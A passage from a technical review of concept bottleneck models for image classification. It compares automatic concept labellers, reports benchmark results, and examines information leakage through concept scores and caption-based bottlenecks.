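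They measured how well the scores separate images that have a concept from images that don't, using AUC. They also measured disentanglement, which is whether each score is about one concept only. A random forest predicts the true concepts from the scores, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of score i's usefulness that goes to predicting concept j. With k concepts, the disentanglement of score i is

1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ logₖ Pᵢⱼ,

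which is 1 if the score helps to predict a single concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them.

The AUC values in the journal version can't be ordinary ones, since most values for automatically labelled models are well below 0.5, the score for guessing. They may be areas under a precision-recall curve, where the score for guessing equals the concept's frequency. A follow-up by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), *Concepts Worth Having*, gives more plausible values for the same systems and adds a dataset of skin lesions. In that dataset, the concepts are seven types of lesion, and the label is whether the lesion is malignant. Each cell of the table gives the F1 score for the label, which combines precision and recall, followed by the average AUC of the concepts.

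| | 3D objects | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.69 / 0.97 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.27 / 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.91 |

Label-free CBM identifies birds almost as well as the CBM with expert labels, although its concept scores are slightly worse than guessing. On faces, all three automatic systems predict the label better than the CBM with expert labels but detect the concepts much worse. Their concepts are also less distinct. On birds, disentanglement is 0.75 with expert labels, 0.61 for VLG-CBM and 0.19 for the other two.

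Task accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of concept quality. In the journal version, task accuracy and concept quality rose together on the 3D objects, but on faces the models with better concepts tended to predict the label slightly worse. These trends come from only five kinds of model per dataset, each trained five times.

The comparison puts LaBo at a disadvantage in one respect, because it was the only system on CUB without a backbone trained to recognise the 200 species. The fixed attribute list also differs from the concepts these systems normally use. A GPT-3 phrase such as "bright red crest" may be easier or harder for CLIP to match than "buff nape" from the list, and no one can check which without labelling the phrases.

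### Labelling with an object detector

VLG-CBM was meant to fix inaccurate concept scores. Srivastava and colleagues thought that CLIP's comparison of a whole image with a phrase was too vague, and wanted evidence that the concept is somewhere in particular. Their method labels the training images as follows:

1. For each photograph, give Grounding DINO the concepts that the language model listed for that photograph's class.
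2. Keep every box that it draws with a confidence above 0.15. A concept with a box counts as present, and all others count as absent.
3. Drop any concept that has no box in any training image. This is supposed to remove sounds and habits, though "a loud caw" got through.
4. Train the concept layer on these yes/no labels. For some training examples, crop the photograph to one box and label it with that concept only, so that the layer learns from the part itself.

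Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against CUB's attributes. At their threshold, it found 97% of the concepts that were present, and 72% of its detections were correct. They thought the incorrect detections did little harm. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowered the share of concepts found from 99% to 87%, but the share of detections that were correct stayed at about 71%. The detector's confidence is apparently a poor guide to which detections are correct.

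The journal study by Debole and colleagues also compared three labellers with people. The third, LLaVA-Phi3, is a small chat model that accepts images and answers yes or no for each concept. Each cell gives average precision, then average recall.

| | 3D objects | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
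| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO is excellent on birds and poor on everything else, and VLG-CBM's concept scores follow the same pattern. Debole and colleagues suggest that detectors do well on images and descriptions like those they were trained on. That could explain the poor results on rendered objects, but it seems a weaker explanation for those on celebrity photographs, which are hardly more unusual than photographs of birds.

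The way VLG-CBM prompts the detector suggests another explanation. On CUB, the prompt includes only concepts of the correct species, so it already contains most of the answer. Knowing that a face belongs to a woman, by contrast, hardly settles whether she has a fringe or wears glasses. If the detector detected nearly every concept in the prompt, its labels would match a list of each species' typical features better than they would match what a person saw in each photograph. This would explain the gap between the precision of 0.97 and the 72% that Srivastava and colleagues found, provided that the first figure comes from species-level labels and the second from labels for each photograph, which neither paper states explicitly.

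### What the labels for CUB can show

The labels usually treated as ground truth for CUB have the same weakness. Koh and colleagues set each label by majority vote within a species, so every photograph of a cardinal has the same 112 labels, even if the bird's legs are out of the frame. A model that recognises the species can therefore predict every label correctly without using features such as the beak.

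*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) compared these labels with the crowdworkers' original answers for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, and on 84% when the workers were certain. Some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, and some from species whose males and females look different. But a model that scores well above 82% on the species-level labels must be predicting some features that are typical of the species but that the photograph doesn't show or the worker missed.

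Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary CBM with two kinds of labels. Its concept AUC was 0.89 with species-level labels and 0.64 with labels for each photograph. The 0.97 for the CBM with expert labels in *Concepts Worth Having* and the 0.91 for VLG-CBM are therefore probably species-level figures too. De Santis and colleagues found a much lower figure for VLG-CBM, 0.62, using automatic labels for individual photographs, though they tested different concepts.

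Saralajew and colleagues also tested whether the evidence for a concept comes from the right part of the bird. They built a model in which each concept score depends on a single known patch of 33 × 33 pixels, then checked whether the patch was close to that part, within 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box.

| Labels used in training | Head concepts near the head | Body concepts near the body |
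|---|---|---|
| One set per species | 80% | 18% |
| One set per photograph | 59% | 46% |

When labels were assigned by species, the model mostly predicted belly, wing and tail concepts from the head, because the head identifies the species best and the species determines all the labels. Labelling each photograph separately weakened this shortcut, but even then only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts were located correctly.

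A second test, which works for any model, blurs the part of the image that a concept describes. Saralajew and colleagues applied it to a concept embedding model, a kind of CBM that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the concept scores fell by an average of 0.034, hardly more than when they blurred a random patch, so someone reading the scores wouldn't have noticed that the evidence was gone. The blurring still changed 19.4% of the predicted species.

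These models learned from people's labels, so replacing the language model's concepts with human ones isn't enough to make scores faithful. Models with language-model concepts have a similar problem. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jeon and colleagues deleted the relevant region, and label-free CBM's scores still kept 87–90% of their value.

### Do newer labellers help?

In the 2026 tests, replacing CLIP with a newer model brought modest gains at best. On the synthetic shapes, DINOv3 raised concept accuracy only from 56% to 58%, though the oracle layer improved from 54% to 78%. LLaVA-Phi3 labelled faces better than CLIP did but rendered objects worse. Debole and colleagues chose this small model partly for its speed, and the strongest current models would probably do much better. GPT-4.1's labels worked well for M-CBM on CUB, but the answers in that test were also generated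 automatically. None of these studies compares a leading model's labels with an expert's.

A small number of human labels helped much more. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues keep the embeddings from CLIP or DINOv3 but ignore the text. Experts label the concepts in a few hundred images, and a Gaussian process predicts the concepts of every other image from the labelled ones whose embeddings are close to it. The influence of a labelled image with embedding z′ on a new one with embedding z is proportional to

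exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ρ²),

where training sets the distance ρ over which influence fades. The method also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so it can ask the experts about the most doubtful concepts first. The table shows the average AUC of the concepts after labelling equivalent to 340 images, which is between 0.7% and 7% of the training set.

| | 3D objects | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
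|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of LaBo, label-free CBM and VLG-CBM | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary CBM, 340 images | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| CLIP embeddings, 340 images | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| DINOv3 embeddings, 340 images | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary CBM, all images | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Even an ordinary CBM trained on 340 labelled images detects concepts better than the automatic systems on three of the four datasets. The exception is the bird dataset, where species-level labels make VLG-CBM's scores look good.

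On skin lesions, LaBo, which relies on CLIP's text embeddings, gets an AUC of 0.57. The same kind of image embeddings with a few hundred expert labels gives 0.88. CLIP's image embeddings evidently contain much of the information about the type of lesion, but the direction given by the text doesn't capture it. A better phrase or a better text network might help, but without labels nobody would know that the score was wrong.

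Collecting such labels takes more work as the concept bank grows. Labelling 340 images takes about 11,000 answers for a bank of 32 concepts and 170,000 for a bank of 500. LaBo's 10,000 concepts would take 3.4 million, nearly as many as crowdworkers gave for the whole of CUB.

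## Do the predictions rest on the meaning of the concepts?

A score can detect its concept perfectly and still carry other information that the final layer can use. Suppose a model scores "red beak" at 0.71 for every photograph of one species and 0.74 for every photograph of another. Both species have red beaks, so both high scores look correct, but the second decimal identifies the species without adding anything about beaks. Researchers call this leakage, and a prediction that depends on it doesn't rest on the meaning of the concept.

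### Leakage in bits

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c the true concepts and ĉ the predicted ones. H is entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the beak is red leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which species it is. Knowing the score as well leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

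To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. The estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses on new data. In tests on synthetic data with adjustable leakage, gradient-boosted trees gave the most reliable estimates. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be, so small estimates are unreliable.

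The result also depends on what counts as the true concept. If "red beak" is a yes/no question, the difference between scores of 0.71 and 0.74 is leakage. If the concept is how red the beak is, and the second species has a slightly redder beak, the scores are accurate. Most tests use yes/no labels as the truth, so accurate differences in redness also count as leakage.

According to Makonnen et al., leakage was first demonstrated in 2021 by Margeloiu et al. and Mahinpei et al. Both showed that when the named concepts don't contain everything the image reveals about the label, the predicted concept scores encode some of the rest. Mahinpei et al. found leakage even with yes/no predictions, though less of it.

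### Leakage from the label and from other concepts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. In both, a concept's score carries more information than the true concept does, about the label in concepts-task leakage and about the other concepts in interconcept leakage.

They illustrate both with a task in which the label is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. When they trained a model with little weight on getting the concepts right, its score for concept 1 resembled the label more than the concept. Suppose the two concepts are independent, each is present half the time, and the score copies the label exactly. The information in bits is then:

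| | About the label | About concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True concept 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Score for concept 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

With such a score, an accurate correction can turn a right prediction into a wrong one. For example, if an image contains only concept 2 and its label is "yes", the score for concept 1 is high. A user who sees that concept 1 is absent may set its score to 0. If the final layer relies on that score, the prediction then changes to "no".

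Makonnen and colleagues' leakage measure, I(y; ĉ | c), would be zero here. The two true concepts together determine the label, so H(y | c) is already zero and the scores can't reduce it. Similarly, the 112 species-level attributes in CUB together nearly identify the species, so a low I(y; ĉ | c) there doesn't show that the scores are free of leakage.

Interconcept leakage is a form of redundancy that can be detected by comparing the concepts' scores but not their texts. The two concepts in the example are independent, but their scores overlap because one score also reflects the other concept. A method that merges concepts with similar scores, such as PS-CBM, might therefore delete a concept that means something different. Bénard and colleagues think the linear final layer makes interconcept leakage worse and also leads to unnecessary concepts.

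The size of the concept bank affects leakage in two opposing ways. A large bank has more scores that can store extra information, but a small one leaves more of the label unexplained, so storing extra information does more to reduce the training loss. Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete concept set among the main causes of leakage, and Makonnen and colleagues generally estimated more leakage with 50 concepts than with 200.

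### Training on shuffled concept labels

These measures need true concept labels, which language-model concepts rarely have. Another approach is to make the concept labels meaningless and check whether the model still works. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, published in November 2026, Seokhun Park gave each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random and retrained several models. The shuffled labels kept their frequencies and correlations but no longer described the images. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing.

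On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, a CBM with yes/no concepts scored 1.0%. Label-free CBM scored 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels.

The reason is probably the same as for random words. A concept layer trained on shuffled labels outputs almost the same score for every image, with small variations in arbitrary directions. Label-free CBM rescales each score to a standard deviation of 1, which magnifies those variations. With up to 892 scores, the final layer can recover most of the embedding. In a model with yes/no concepts, such variations rarely change an answer.

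Label-free CBM normally drops any concept whose trained unit doesn't follow CLIP's scores, which would have caught this failure. Park had to switch off that check because it would have removed every concept. The result shows that the final layer can classify without meaningful concepts, but not how much it depends on their meaning when the labels are correct.

### Revealing the true values

Park also trained models on the correct labels and then replaced their predicted concepts with the true values, in random order. This should improve the class predictions if the final layer uses the concepts as named. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the "true" values are yes/no labels from CLIP. In label-free CBM, Park replaced each score with the average score of the training images that had the same label.

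| | None revealed | 10 revealed | 50 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, yes/no concepts | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, label-free CBM | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, yes/no concepts | 62.0% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100, label-free CBM | 64.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |

Label-free CBM gets worse as it receives more true concept values. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the whole sequence up to all 143 concepts, is 66.5%, so its accuracy must eventually fall well below 77.8%. With yes/no concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises to about 75% once all the values are known.

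Park attributes the decline to leakage, but redundancy could also cause it. In the earlier model with weights of 5 on "winged" and −3 on "has wings", the final layer can use a slight difference between the two scores, and replacing both scores with averages removes that difference. The final layer was also not trained on such two-valued scores. Whatever the cause, the model gets worse when the user enters correct values.

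### Glorps and Drents

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the right concepts are known. The images show invented robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, and a formula determines the type from features such as the shape of the head or feet. An ordinary network without concepts classifies 88% of the robots correctly.

They trained CBMs on five concept sets:

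- the seven concepts in the formula;
- twelve concepts that annotators would list after seeing only six of the ten kinds of feet;
- the same twelve, labelled by CLIP;
- twelve concepts written by a language model;
- twelve single words ranked by CLIP.

The last three sets used label-free CBM. The table shows accuracy after correcting up to one, three or all of each robot's concepts to their true values.

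| Concept set | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the formula | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| From annotators | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| From a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

A model with the right concepts needs only one correction to become more accurate than the ordinary network. But when the concepts or labels are automatic, even perfect corrections lower its accuracy, and the model with CLIP's labels ends up only slightly better than random guessing. The architecture of label-free CBM isn't the only cause, because accuracy also fell in an energy-based CBM, which learns to detect concepts and predict the label jointly. With CLIP's labels, it dropped from 83.8% to 66.2% after at most one correction.

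To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each predicted concept score to yes or no and fed it back into the model. This changed none of the yes-or-no answers, but accuracy on the automatic sets fell by about as much as it had with the true values. The models therefore depended on the exact scores, and the researchers conclude that the models relied on leakage. Some of the information lost in rounding may be legitimate, such as the model's confidence that a robot had pointed feet, but that wouldn't explain why the true values did no better than the model's own rounded predictions.

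Missing concepts also limit how much corrections help. The annotators' set has no concept that describes the feet of the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar kind of foot. With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

The benefit of corrections also depends on who makes them. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the questions correctly. Across the formula's and the annotators' concepts together, the expert's answers achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. With the formula's concepts alone, the language model's corrections slightly lowered accuracy. The language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

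A second benchmark tests a bottleneck whose concepts are complete. The models check computer-generated images of Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. When the models had to be right 99% of the time and pass uncertain cases to a person, a CBM handled 80% of the boards by itself, while a network without concepts handled 3%. But errors add up across concepts. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards have at least one error, and at 3% more than half do.

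### Accurate scores can leak, and inaccurate ones need not

The "red beak" scores of 0.71 and 0.74 would both pass every test of concept faithfulness in the previous section that rounds scores to yes or no, because both round to the correct answer. The prediction could still depend entirely on the second decimal. An oracle layer, which applies the true rule from concepts to classes, wouldn't reveal this either, because it doesn't use the extra information that a trained final layer would.

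Knees are an example of the opposite case. Even with the formula's concepts, the CBM's detector for knees was no better than guessing. But the model had still learned to use the concept's meaning, since the final layer gave knees a weight and correcting the detector's score improved the prediction. When Skirzyński and colleagues changed the training so that this weight became zero, the gain from correcting all the concepts fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

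Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault, as the titles *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicate. One argument for leakage is that it keeps a model accurate when concepts are missing, and the robot benchmark gives this some support. With the annotators' incomplete concept set, a concept embedding model, which passes a vector for each concept to the final layer, reached 85.8% before any corrections, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary CBM.

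Parisini and colleagues describe the harm this can do. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts covers. If the score for tumour grade comes to encode the spread, the recommendations may improve. But a doctor who corrects the grade also overwrites the information about the spread, and has no way of knowing this.

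### Looking for a concept only where it is expected

With language-model concepts, leakage can also come from how a system labels its training images. VLG-CBM uses its object detector to look for a concept only in photographs of the classes for which the language model listed that concept. Suppose there are four equally common species: the cardinal and the summer tanager, which are red, and the goldfinch and the crow, which aren't. The language model lists "red plumage" for the cardinal and "bright rosy feathers" for the tanager. VLG-CBM then never checks the tanager photographs for "red plumage", so it labels that concept "absent" in all of them.

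| | Cardinal | Summer tanager | Goldfinch | Crow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the plumage red? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Training label for "red plumage" | yes | no | no | no |

A concept layer that learns these labels well has learned to detect cardinals. The true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. Adding the score removes that uncertainty for the two red species but not for the others, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. Correcting the score for a red tanager also makes the prediction worse. A user who sees a score of 0 for "red plumage" will set it to 1, which makes the model more likely to predict a cardinal.

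This is why VLG-CBM could recognise birds from concepts such as "bird pizza". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis et al.) calls the original VLG-CBM effectively a black box.

Merging concepts before labelling reduces the problem. If both species share one "red plumage" concept, the detector looks for it in photographs of both. But the labels still depend on the language model listing the concept for every species that has it. The full solution is to check every concept on every image. When De Santis and colleagues did this on CUB, accuracy dropped substantially for both real concepts and random words. With short explanations, the real concepts did only slightly better than the random words. They estimate that checking ImageNet the same way would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor. M-CBM avoids most of that computation by labelling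 only a sample of images for each concept, which costs roughly $370 in total.

### Do yes/no concepts stop it?

Rounding the concept scores to yes or no removes any information stored in the second decimal. The loss of accuracy was small in Park's tests with networks trained end to end, where yes/no concepts scored 0.3 points lower than probabilities on CUB, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. A model may also need more concepts with yes/no scores, as AnyBottle did.

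Parisini and colleagues say that yes/no models can't leak by definition, which seems to contradict what Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021. The difference is probably in how the final layer is trained. Parisini and colleagues mean models whose final layer is trained on the true concept values, so its training data doesn't include the detector's errors. If it is trained on the detector's outputs instead, it can use any errors that depend on the class. For example, a detector might always label one species' orange beak as red, and "red beak" would then separate that species from others without red beaks. In a large concept bank, many such errors could add up, much as 22 random yes/no boundaries can separate 200 points.

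Training the final layer on true concept values is therefore safer, but concepts generated by a language model usually have only labels from CLIP or a detector. A final layer trained on those labels would also fit their systematic errors.

Park's own model, LC-CBM, keeps the yes/no concepts and also makes corrections spread to related concepts, so the user no longer has to find and correct every duplicate. It sorts images into hidden groups with typical combinations of concepts. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to either of two groups. In one, "winged" and "has wings" each have a probability of 0.9, and in the other, 0.1. Before any correction, each concept has a probability of 0.5. When a user confirms "winged", the probability of the first group rises to 0.9, and the probability of "has wings" rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

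LC-CBM reached 72.4% on CUB, compared with 67.3% for the ordinary yes/no model. Five corrections raised LC-CBM to 96.9% and the ordinary model to 76.8%. Real users would probably gain less, because the corrections come from CUB's species-level labels.

Limiting the number of concepts per class, as NEC does, is a weaker remedy because it doesn't change what each score contains. A single score that detects cardinals is enough to leak class information, even if the explanation uses few concepts.

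### Captions as the bottleneck

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the concept scores with ordinary text. Their system, CaBM, has no concept list to fill or prune:

1. A model that accepts images, usually the small Qwen3-VL-2B, writes five captions for each photograph. The prompt asks for visible features such as colour, shape and pattern, and discourages naming the object.
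2. A filter replaces any class names or names of broader groups with a neutral term such as "the object".
3. RoBERTa, a language model that Cagliyan and colleagues fine-tune for the task, predicts the class from each caption. CaBM averages the five results.
4. To explain the model, the system deletes phrases from the captions and measures how far the total for the right class falls. It groups similar phrases into concepts.

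CaBM reaches 76.9% on CUB and 96.4% on CIFAR-10. It gets only 84.2% on flowers, where the other CBMs compared get at least 94%, apparently because captions omit details that matter there. It also can't explain an existing image classifier, because it replaces the classifier.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction, but information can still leak through the wording of the captions. The design does block two other routes, because the text classifier never sees the image and its training can't change the captions. But the classifier learns from a caption's full wording, which can contain more information than the caption states. If the captioning model tends to write "crimson" for cardinals and "scarlet" for tanagers, the classifier can tell the birds apart by the choice of synonym, even if both birds are the same red. The difference between 0.71 and 0.74 can leak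 information in the same way.

The captioning model may also recognise the bird. It could then describe what cardinals usually look like, including a raised crest, even though the crest is flattened in this photograph. Removing the word "cardinal" afterwards doesn't remove the influence of having recognised one. The accuracy on CUB gives some reason to suspect this, because a linear classifier given the crowdworkers' answers to all 312 questions about each photograph identified only 47% of the birds. The captions may be more accurate than the crowdworkers' answers, and RoBERTa is a far more powerful classifier, but information about the species could also explain part of the difference.

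The evidence from Cagliyan and colleagues doesn't settle whether the predictions rest on the meaning of the concepts. In one test, they took the 20 classes that the model misclassified most often and added the top phrase for the correct class to each caption. On CUB, accuracy on those classes rose from 41.7% to 55.5%. But the method ranks phrases by how strongly they support a class, so adding the top phrase should help whether or not the photograph shows the feature. A meaningless code word would also raise accuracy if it had appeared only in captions of cardinals.

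In another test, CaBM's phrases replaced VLG-CBM's usual concepts, and accuracy on CUB rose from 75.8% to 76.3%. Since VLG-CBM also does well with random words, this result is weak evidence of the phrases' quality.

In a more direct test, a second language model would rewrite each caption in a fixed form without seeing the image, using one standard word for each colour, shape and pattern. A sharp fall in accuracy would show that the original wording mattered. People could also mark the statements that are false or not visible in the photograph, and the classifier could be run again without them. This would help show whether the captions describe the photograph or only the typical bird.
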